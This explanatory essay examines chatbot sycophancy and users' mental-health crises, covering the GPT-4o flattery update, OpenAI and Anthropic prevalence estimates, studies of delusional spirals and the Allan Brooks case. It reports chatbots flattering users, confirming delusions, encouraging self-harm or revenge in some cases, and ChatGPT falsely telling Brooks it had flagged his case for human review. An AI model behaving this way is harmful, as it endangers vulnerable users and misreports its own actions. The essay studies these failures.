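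GG remained the default until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, about 100 days after the rollback. OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt in the meantime, so users didn't get back exactly the product they had in early April. The Times reports that during that spring and summer, some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day while it confirmed whatever they had come to believe. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had found a formula that would break the internet. The newspaper's reporters identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot. Nine of them ended up in hospital, and three died.

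Those figures count the cases that reporters found. They don't show how many crises ChatGPT caused, or which version each person was using. GG can't account for all of them, because Altman was already receiving strange emails in March, and GG came out only at the end of that month. HH may have added to the problem during its few days in use. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, said he had received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" in his inbox as usual, though he called this purely anecdotal.

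The public flattery came to light much sooner than the private crises. Ordinary users could recognise flattery, and very few of them had to complain for it to be noticed. If one person in 100,000 had complained online, there would have been 5,000 complaints. A user whom the chatbot has convinced that they made a great discovery sees no fault to report. The emails to Altman came from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Anyone who talks to a chatbot every day, including someone in crisis, also raises its rate of daily return.

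OpenAI could have looked for these people, but according to the Times, its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company could act quickly on something it did monitor. That June, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags, and the release notes mention no public outcry.

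The company also had an early warning about heavy use. A study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, published in March 2025, found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount, the safety researchers thought of prompting users to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was set aside for months. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but a reminder to take a break would have been an easy precaution.

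### Would an existing test have been enough?

Researchers had tests for sycophancy well before April 2025. The Times dates Anthropic's tests to 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two sets of test questions that anyone could download. In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* found the behaviour in five AI assistants, and *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* described further tests and, as its title indicates, a remedy. OpenAI therefore didn't need half a billion users to learn that chatbots flatter people, or that it should test for this.

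It is less certain that the existing tests would have stopped HH. The early evaluations reviewed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often a model repeats the answer a user prefers. One test from *Simple synthetic data* checks whether a model that has rejected a plainly false statement will accept it when the user agrees with it. HH's most notorious replies had little to do with facts, and a model could correct every false statement and still call every business plan brilliant. ELEPHANT, a later test described in the same review, comes closer to what went wrong because it measures excessive validation of how users want to see themselves.

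Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should certainly have had tests for sycophancy. But he also asked what those tests would have shown.

OpenAI's later work suggests that it could have built a suitable test before releasing HH. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports an offline evaluation using messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline test thus ranked the two models in the same order as real use did. Building it required knowledge of what people write to ChatGPT,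 which OpenAI had been collecting since 2022 and could get without releasing HH.

In the same document, OpenAI was much less confident about emotional dependency and mental distress. It called these especially hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be rare.

### Warnings from Replika

Rare harms are hard to measure, but OpenAI employees had seen signs of this one five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company let outside developers build on its language model. Replika's maker was one of them, and its app let people create a chatbot friend. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and Replika's former head of AI told the Times that many users fell in love with their chatbots.

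Adler recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people in such a state were trusting a model that nobody had trained to provide therapy. When she asked it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. A single tester who thought to ask could find this problem without a large user base.

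Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the technology. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they wished. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule covered the erotic messages but did not address lonely or suicidal people becoming attached to chatbots that never discussed sex.

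More hints came in 2023, after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened people and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended.

Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in 2025, with hindsight, but her tests and the internal debate date from 2020 and 2021. They support her claim about emotional dependence and dangerous answers to people in crisis, but they are weaker evidence that anyone expected a chatbot to spend weeks persuading a recruiter that he had discovered revolutionary mathematics. Nobody in 2020 could have worked out from Replika's forums how many such people there would be among 500 million users. OpenAI could have started counting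 them once ChatGPT had a mass audience, but it still wasn't looking for them in the spring of 2025.

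## What companies count in their users' conversations

In October 2025, six months after the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The estimates appear in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about a version of GPT-5 trained to respond better to such users. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Both companies used automated systems to search conversations that outsiders can't read.

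### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI estimated the weekly prevalence of three kinds of sign, meaning the share of users or messages that show each one. The shares in the table below are OpenAI's. The numbers of people are those shares multiplied by the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month, and by a round one billion.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million users | Of 1 billion users | Share of messages |
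|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

The column for a billion users is only an illustration, because it assumes that the shares stayed the same while the mix of users changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new estimate of prevalence.

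Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. The symptoms of mania include grandiose ideas, extra energy and less need for sleep, according to a health service quoted by the Australian Psychological Society. OpenAI uses "heightened attachment" to mean signs that someone may be clinging to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships, their well-being or their obligations.

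The 0.15% figure is the share of users whose conversations had explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure is a share of messages and also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can appear in several rows of the table, for example as both suicidal and attached to ChatGPT, so the share of users with at least one of the signs lies somewhere between 0.15% and 0.37%, or between 1.2 million and 3 million people at the time.

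ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo, so the 0.01% with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to about 1.8 million messages, or roughly three for each of the 560,000 people. The messages could be spread unevenly, with many people sending one and a few sending hundreds.

It is also unclear who the 0.07% estimate leaves out. OpenAI's guide for classifying conversations covers milder signals such as isolated delusions, but the estimate refers to possible emergencies. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it would classify someone like the recruiter in Toronto, who was calm enough to work on his formula for weeks but was wrong about what it could do.

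These estimates describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. For live traffic, OpenAI reported only the percentage by which bad replies fell, not how many remained. It gave absolute scores for deliberately difficult test conversations, but error rates on those don't represent ordinary use. Williams and colleagues later counted 32.1 emotional reliance violations per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, slightly more than the 30 messages per 100,000 that showed heightened attachment in October 2025. This doesn't mean that every attached user got a bad reply, because a model can encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it, and the two counts used different definitions and samples.

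### False alarms

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement can greatly alter the result when events are so rare. In a footnote, it explained the problem in terms of precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. OpenAI wrote that it had to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

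Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and that a detector is right 99% of the time, both for these messages and for all others. A million messages then contain 100 real cases, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the 10,098 flagged messages are real cases, so a company that reported the number of flags as the number of cases would give a figure about 100 times too high.

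In general, if p is the true prevalence, r the recall and f the share of harmless messages that the detector flags,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When the share of real cases (p) is tiny, precision depends mostly on how the false positive rate (f) compares with p. In the example, raising recall from 99% to 100% would catch one more real case. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms, and roughly half of the remaining flags would be real.

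OpenAI's estimate of 0.01% of messages can't be the raw output of a detector like the one in the example, which would flag about 1% of messages even if nobody were ill. Either the company's system raises far fewer false alarms or the company corrected for them. The post doesn't give the system's precision or recall, so readers can't tell how far off the estimates might be.

A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct the count by subtracting f from the share of messages flagged and dividing the result by r − f. In the example, the detector flags 1.0098% of messages. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.0098%, and dividing by 0.98 gives the true prevalence of 0.01%. But the company has to know f very precisely. If it believes that f is 1% and the real value is 0.995%, the corrected estimate is about half the true prevalence. If the real value is 0.98%, the corrected estimate is negative.

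Having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged messages is more reliable. If they read 1,000 and judged 10 to be real, the estimate would be roughly 100 real cases among all 10,098 flags. With so few real cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55 to 185. The clinicians would also have to look for missed cases among the unflagged messages. In the example, there is only one in nearly 990,000 messages, so they would probably never find it.

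A second detector can check what the first one flags. If it is also right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it keeps 98 of the 99 real cases and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. The two would probably share some mistakes, because convincing fiction can mislead both. Anthropic runs a live classifier on Claude that detects when a user might need a helpline, and it is designed to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. Flagging fiction does little harm if a novelist is only shown a helpline number, but counting those flags would inflate an estimate of how many users are in crisis.

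Experts may also disagree about which cases are real. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in these areas were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Diagnosing users from a few typed messages is probably no easier than judging replies.

### A week and a year

A weekly share is a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If the 0.15% were entirely different people each week, the yearly share would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. With 800 million users, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 62 million people.

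The yearly share is 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs. An average of four weeks would give just under 2%, or about 16 million people. For psychosis and mania, the same reasoning puts the yearly share between 0.07% and 3.6%. These estimates assume a fixed set of users, but people join and leave ChatGPT throughout the year.

A company could narrow the range by checking how often the same accounts recur, though OpenAI's post gives only weekly figures. If about a million people are in danger for most of the year, the company might concentrate on the few accounts that its system flags repeatedly. If 60 million people each have one bad week, most of their accounts will show no earlier warning signs, and the model has to respond well the first time.

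### How Anthropic graded 1.5 million conversations

OpenAI counted users who seemed to be in trouble. Anthropic also examined whether the chatbot's replies could make their problems worse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The study measures disempowerment potential, which is how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical work, and conversations where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

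The scale for beliefs, called reality distortion potential, comes closest to measuring the delusions that the New York Times reported. In one example from the grading instructions, a user thinks a neighbour is spying through a smart TV. The rating is moderate if Claude replies that this is absolutely possible and recommends unplugging the set. In a severe example, a user spends more than 40 messages describing instructions from their dead mother, and Claude confirms that the instructions are real and advises following them in a financial decision. The scale excludes role-play that the user knows is fictional.

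Other scales cover what the study calls amplifying factors, such as emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot and vulnerability. These aren't harmful in themselves but may make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability includes being in an acute crisis or facing an immediate threat to one's safety.

To protect privacy, no researcher read the sampled conversations. Software grouped similar ones and wrote a summary of each group. The team could then describe common patterns, although the summaries didn't always match the conversations.

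### What the graders found

Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe distortion potential was rarer for value judgments (1 in 2,100) and actions (1 in 6,000). About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

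One group of severe cases consisted of persecution stories, which often ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, some running to 200 exchanges, users claimed to be time travellers or divine beings and Claude agreed. The false belief more commonly came from the user, who asked for confirmation, got it from Claude, and built on the answer. Claude seldom invented the belief. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the distortion grew as the conversation continued.

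The researchers also looked for signs in conversations that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, which they call actualized distortion. They found it in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most kept their false beliefs, and those who later regretted their actions may never have returned to tell Claude. The researchers therefore think 0.048% is probably a lower bound, although they could check the classifier that detects actualized distortion against only a handful of real examples.

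Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, although the chart on Anthropic's website shows about 9.5%. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, the rate was close to zero. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could therefore have a much higher overall average than Claude without behaving any worse.

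To check the model's grading, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. These matched the model's ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of them 96% of the time. In a separate check, the initial screening wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so the study probably misses some real cases.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that would account for about 1,100 of them. Fifty test conversations are too few to show that the error rate is below 1%. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the model had rated none of them as severe, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 6%. The team also deliberately included extra severe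 cases among the 50, which helps check whether the model recognises them but leaves fewer harmless conversations to test for false alarms.

Most of the severe ratings are probably right, since the summaries describe detailed, recurring patterns that match cases known from elsewhere. Where the model did err, it probably rated a moderate case as severe, and moderate cases are still concerning. The study is good evidence that Claude sometimes confirmed delusions in ordinary use in December 2025. The 0.076% figure is much less certain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

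The rate is also hard to compare with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users. Someone who starts 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to appear in a random sample of conversations as someone who starts one. The study graded each conversation separately, so a person who opens a new chat every morning to continue the same delusion could appear as a series of mild cases.

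### What users liked

Sharma and colleagues separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more favourable ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret.

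These results fit OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure and are direct evidence that users tend to approve of a chatbot that has confirmed their false beliefs. But few users rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. A thumbs up also doesn't show whether the same person would have liked a more sceptical answer just as much.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. Part of the increase could come from a change in what people rate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are concerning and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model eliminates the complaints, the concerning share rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though the number of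 concerning conversations hasn't changed.

The team then tested whether Anthropic's training would discourage the behaviour. Developers often train a separate program, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. The researchers selected 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates, which imitates increasingly strong training.

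The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither rewarded nor penalised them much. Training on its scores alone would therefore probably leave the problem largely unchanged. However, the prompts don't represent ordinary use, and the automated grader sometimes graded replies differently despite no apparent difference between them, which could hide a small effect.

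Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million conversations from March and April 2026, which the company cut to about 639,000 by keeping one per user. About 6% were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these requests overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Sycophancy is a much broader category than confirming a delusion, so these percentages don't show that confirming delusions had become more common since December.

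### How much distress is normal?

OpenAI pointed out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many users in distress. Finding out whether ChatGPT's users are unusual requires comparing how common a condition is among them with how common the same condition is in the general population (the base rate) over the same length of time.

Surveys usually ask about the past year. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and 1% to 2% report having made a plan. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers a single week, so it does not show that the company's users are ten times less likely to plan suicide.

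If 1.5% of people plan suicide at some point in the year and each is at risk for about five weeks, then about 0.15% would be planning it in any given week, the same as OpenAI's figure. One would expect that figure if ChatGPT's users resembled American adults and always told the chatbot about their plans. If only one in ten of those planning suicide told it, the true rate would be 1.5% a week, ten times the expected level. One can't say whether OpenAI's figure is high or low without knowing how long people are at risk and how many confide in ChatGPT.

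OpenAI's figure for psychosis is also hard to compare with rates in the general population. The World Health Organization (WHO) has estimated that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, one of several conditions that cause psychosis. Schizophrenia usually lasts for years, so its weekly and yearly prevalence are similar. OpenAI's 0.07% is about a fifth of the WHO's estimate, but many people with schizophrenia are stable on medication or never mention their symptoms to a chatbot, and OpenAI's category also includes mania.

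People in distress may also be more likely to bring their troubles to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. Distress could therefore be common in conversations because distressed people seek out chatbots, even if the chatbots caused none of it.

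A normal rate would not show that a chatbot is safe either. Suppose ChatGPT caused psychosis every week in 5,000 people who would otherwise have stayed well. They would make up less than 1% of the 560,000 users with possible signs, and OpenAI's estimate would still round to 0.07%. Investigators would have to look for harm on that scale in individual conversations and patients' records.

Companies could learn more from A/B tests, which assign users to models at random, so the groups should start out equally distressed. By the earlier sample-size rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% would take about 2.3 million users in each group, or more if the detector raises many false alarms. A company with 800 million users could run a test that large for any major update. Neither OpenAI's post nor the Anthropic study reports such a comparison.

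### Who can check the counts

OpenAI and Anthropic define the categories, run the detectors and decide what to publish. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler's warning that companies will be more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Raicu notes that OpenAI used the subtitle of its post to advertise a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies.

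Adler has called for companies to disclose more. A company that publishes a figure can also choose the definition that produces it, though his point about incentives doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, and Anthropic did publish unflattering findings about its own product. It is also unclear how much the companies examine themselves. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

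The companies have a serious reason to be cautious because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Removing names may not be enough to protect these users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) considers an intruder who narrows a group of conversations about ending a relationship down to twenty real people. All twenty could be harmed even though none would be identified for certain.

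The appendix describes a compromise that Anthropic tried in 2026 with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received totals and summaries of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it had no control over their conclusions. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries. Anthropic believes these were the first public studies of an AI company's usage data by independent researchers.

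Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. The appendix also warns about exaggerated findings. If researchers require Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however trivial, so they should always allow the answer "nothing notable".

This arrangement lets outsiders choose the questions, but they still can't compare Claude's answers with the users' actual conversations. The teams could test their questions on WildChat, whose ChatGPT conversations anyone can read. That would help them catch badly worded questions, but WildChat may contain few conversations with people in crisis.

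The privacy protections also hide rare users in particular, because Anthropic's system drops any group with too few people or conversations. The company plans to raise the minimum substantially. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 with severe reality distortion potential. If these were split among persecution stories, divine identities, medical conspiracies and other themes, some groups could fall below the minimum. A larger sample would help, and Anthropic analysed six times as many conversations in its own study.

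A company could publish some of the missing information without exposing users or releasing their conversations. This includes its detector's precision and recall, the share of flagged accounts that reappear within a year, and the rates in each arm of an A/B test. Outside clinicians could also write realistic test messages, including fiction and dark jokes, and the company could report how many its detector wrongly flagged.

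## Delusions: chat transcripts and clinical records

A count of users in trouble doesn't explain how a person comes to believe something absurd over weeks of conversation, so researchers have read complete transcripts and psychiatrists have searched their patients' records. Many of them call what they found "AI psychosis", although no diagnostic manual recognises it. They disagree about whether chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or merely feature in them.

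### How a spiral could work

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and the chatbot's validation of it strengthen each other over a series of exchanges. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism for this in *Technological folie à deux*. Psychiatrists use the term "folie à deux" for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, and tells a chatbot that two of them stopped talking when he walked in. The chatbot replies that his instincts are probably right and suggests other signs to watch for. He finds some and returns more convinced. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now includes his suspicion, its own agreement and the new "evidence", so it becomes more likely to agree again. Meanwhile, he confides less in friends, who might have offered a more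 ordinary explanation.

Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be more susceptible because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people because they talk to chatbots more and have fewer people to contradict them. According to the University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, a delusion shared by two people often ends only after someone separates them. A family can't separate a relative from a chatbot if nobody knows the relative is using it.

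To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoid. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a user may be more suggestible than a person. Two of the researchers treat patients in British clinics, where they have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

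### Would a perfectly rational user be safe?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who reasons without error. The user wants to know which of two claims is true and at first thinks them equally likely. In each round she states one claim, chosen with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true claim, and reports one.

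An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the claim she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100%.

The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds on the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she has received n more reports for the false claim than for the true one, her odds on the false claim are 1.5ⁿ to 1. To be 99% sure of it, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which requires 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one (1.5¹² is about 130). An impartial chatbot is very unlikely to produce that many, because most of the evidence supports the true claim. With a sycophantic chatbot, a single invented confirmation raises her belief from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to state the false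 claim again and receive another confirmation.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the share of users who became that sure was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. If each true piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the user's false claim, a chatbot choosing between two pieces can find one that supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As long as the user keeps stating the claim, selection alone can make evidence that favours the truth appear to favour the claim.

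The researchers also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users spiralled much less, but when up to half the replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more than they did with an impartial chatbot. When the share was higher, they tended to notice the sycophancy. Selected facts misled them more easily than invented ones, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces.

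The model relies on some strong assumptions. The user's only source of information is the chatbot, and in the basic version she reasons perfectly but trusts it when she shouldn't. She also begins undecided, whereas few people think there is a 50% chance that they have discovered a formula that could break the internet. If she started at 1%, she would need a lead of 23 reports, and at first she would state the false claim only once in 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a user who starts out more sceptical spirals less often, though sycophancy still raises the rate. The model shows that a user can reason well and still be misled, but it is better at explaining how a belief grows than how an outlandish one begins.

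### Allan Brooks and his formula

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the New York Times report on him. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update to ChatGPT, he talked to the chatbot for 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. He came to believe that his formula could power a levitation beam.

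Brooks tried to tell other people about his discovery and began to doubt it when nobody responded. WAER (2026), a public radio station, reports that he then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it conceded none of it was real. Brooks said he had suicidal thoughts afterwards, and he went into therapy. Another man, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks in the Times.

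Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript, which runs to more than a million words. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) reports that after Brooks realised he had been misled, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for review at OpenAI. It repeatedly said that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was marked for human review, but it had no way to do any of this. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature, and it confirmed that it hadn't.

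A user who believes such a message may wait for help that isn't coming. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's actual support staff and described the psychological harm in detail. According to Adler, the staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings, and didn't pass the case to the team responsible for safety.

Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI developed for its research with MIT and released publicly. Futurism reports that they flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90%. The agreement figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a chatbot helping someone plan a holiday may also agree with nearly everything. The uniqueness figure seems more unusual, because it is hard to think of an ordinary conversation in which a chatbot tells the user how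 special he is in nine out of ten replies. OpenAI could have used these classifiers to find the conversation while it was still going on.

### Nineteen people's conversations

To examine whether other spirals resemble Brooks's, a Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages from 19 people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). Some participants volunteered through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The team left out transcripts that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion.

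The researchers read samples and developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Its reliability varied between codes, and it was close to useless at recognising when a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities.

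Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their own messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. About half the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One participant first used a chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe that a character was real and sentient.

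Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. They had no comparison group of ordinary users and don't claim that their codes can distinguish delusional conversations from normal ones.

The chatbot's replies to people in crisis are alarming even without a comparison group. The researchers checked by hand every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

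The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33% and 17%. The 17% is probably an error, because elsewhere the paper gives it as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. In one exchange, a user threatened to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

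After messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and express more affection.

The 19 transcripts may underrepresent the most persistent delusions. People usually volunteer for a study of chatbot harm, or join a support group, only after they have realised that something went wrong. Someone who still believes in the formula wouldn't do either.

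### Who leads whom?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues used nearly the same set of messages to ask whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. The model fitted the transcripts far better when it included the influence of the chatbot's messages on the user.

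A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot at first, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but lasted longer. Overall, the chatbot influenced itself the most. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and raised the same odds for the user's next message by about half.

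Adler recommends nudging users to end long chats and start new ones. This result suggests why that might help, since a new chat does not contain the model's earlier endorsements. However, some of Moore and colleagues' participants deliberately carried the delusion over by saving messages that seemed to bring back "their" chatbot and pasting them into each new conversation.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages influenced the user's. Suppose a user stays up all night and gets steadily more deluded from lack of sleep, while the chatbot agrees with everything. The chatbot's delusional messages would still come before many of the user's and could help to predict them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could produce the pattern. Their software also mislabelled messages. When it flagged a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only 67%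 of the time.

### What doctors wrote down

Cases that reach journalists and support groups show that delusions occur among chatbot users, but not how often. The New York Times's count of nearly 50 crises came from its own reporting, not from a systematic search of patients or users. By early 2026, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, according to Chandra and colleagues. In October 2025, Nolan cited researchers who knew of at least 17 cases. Each total depends on who collected the reports and who knew where to send them.

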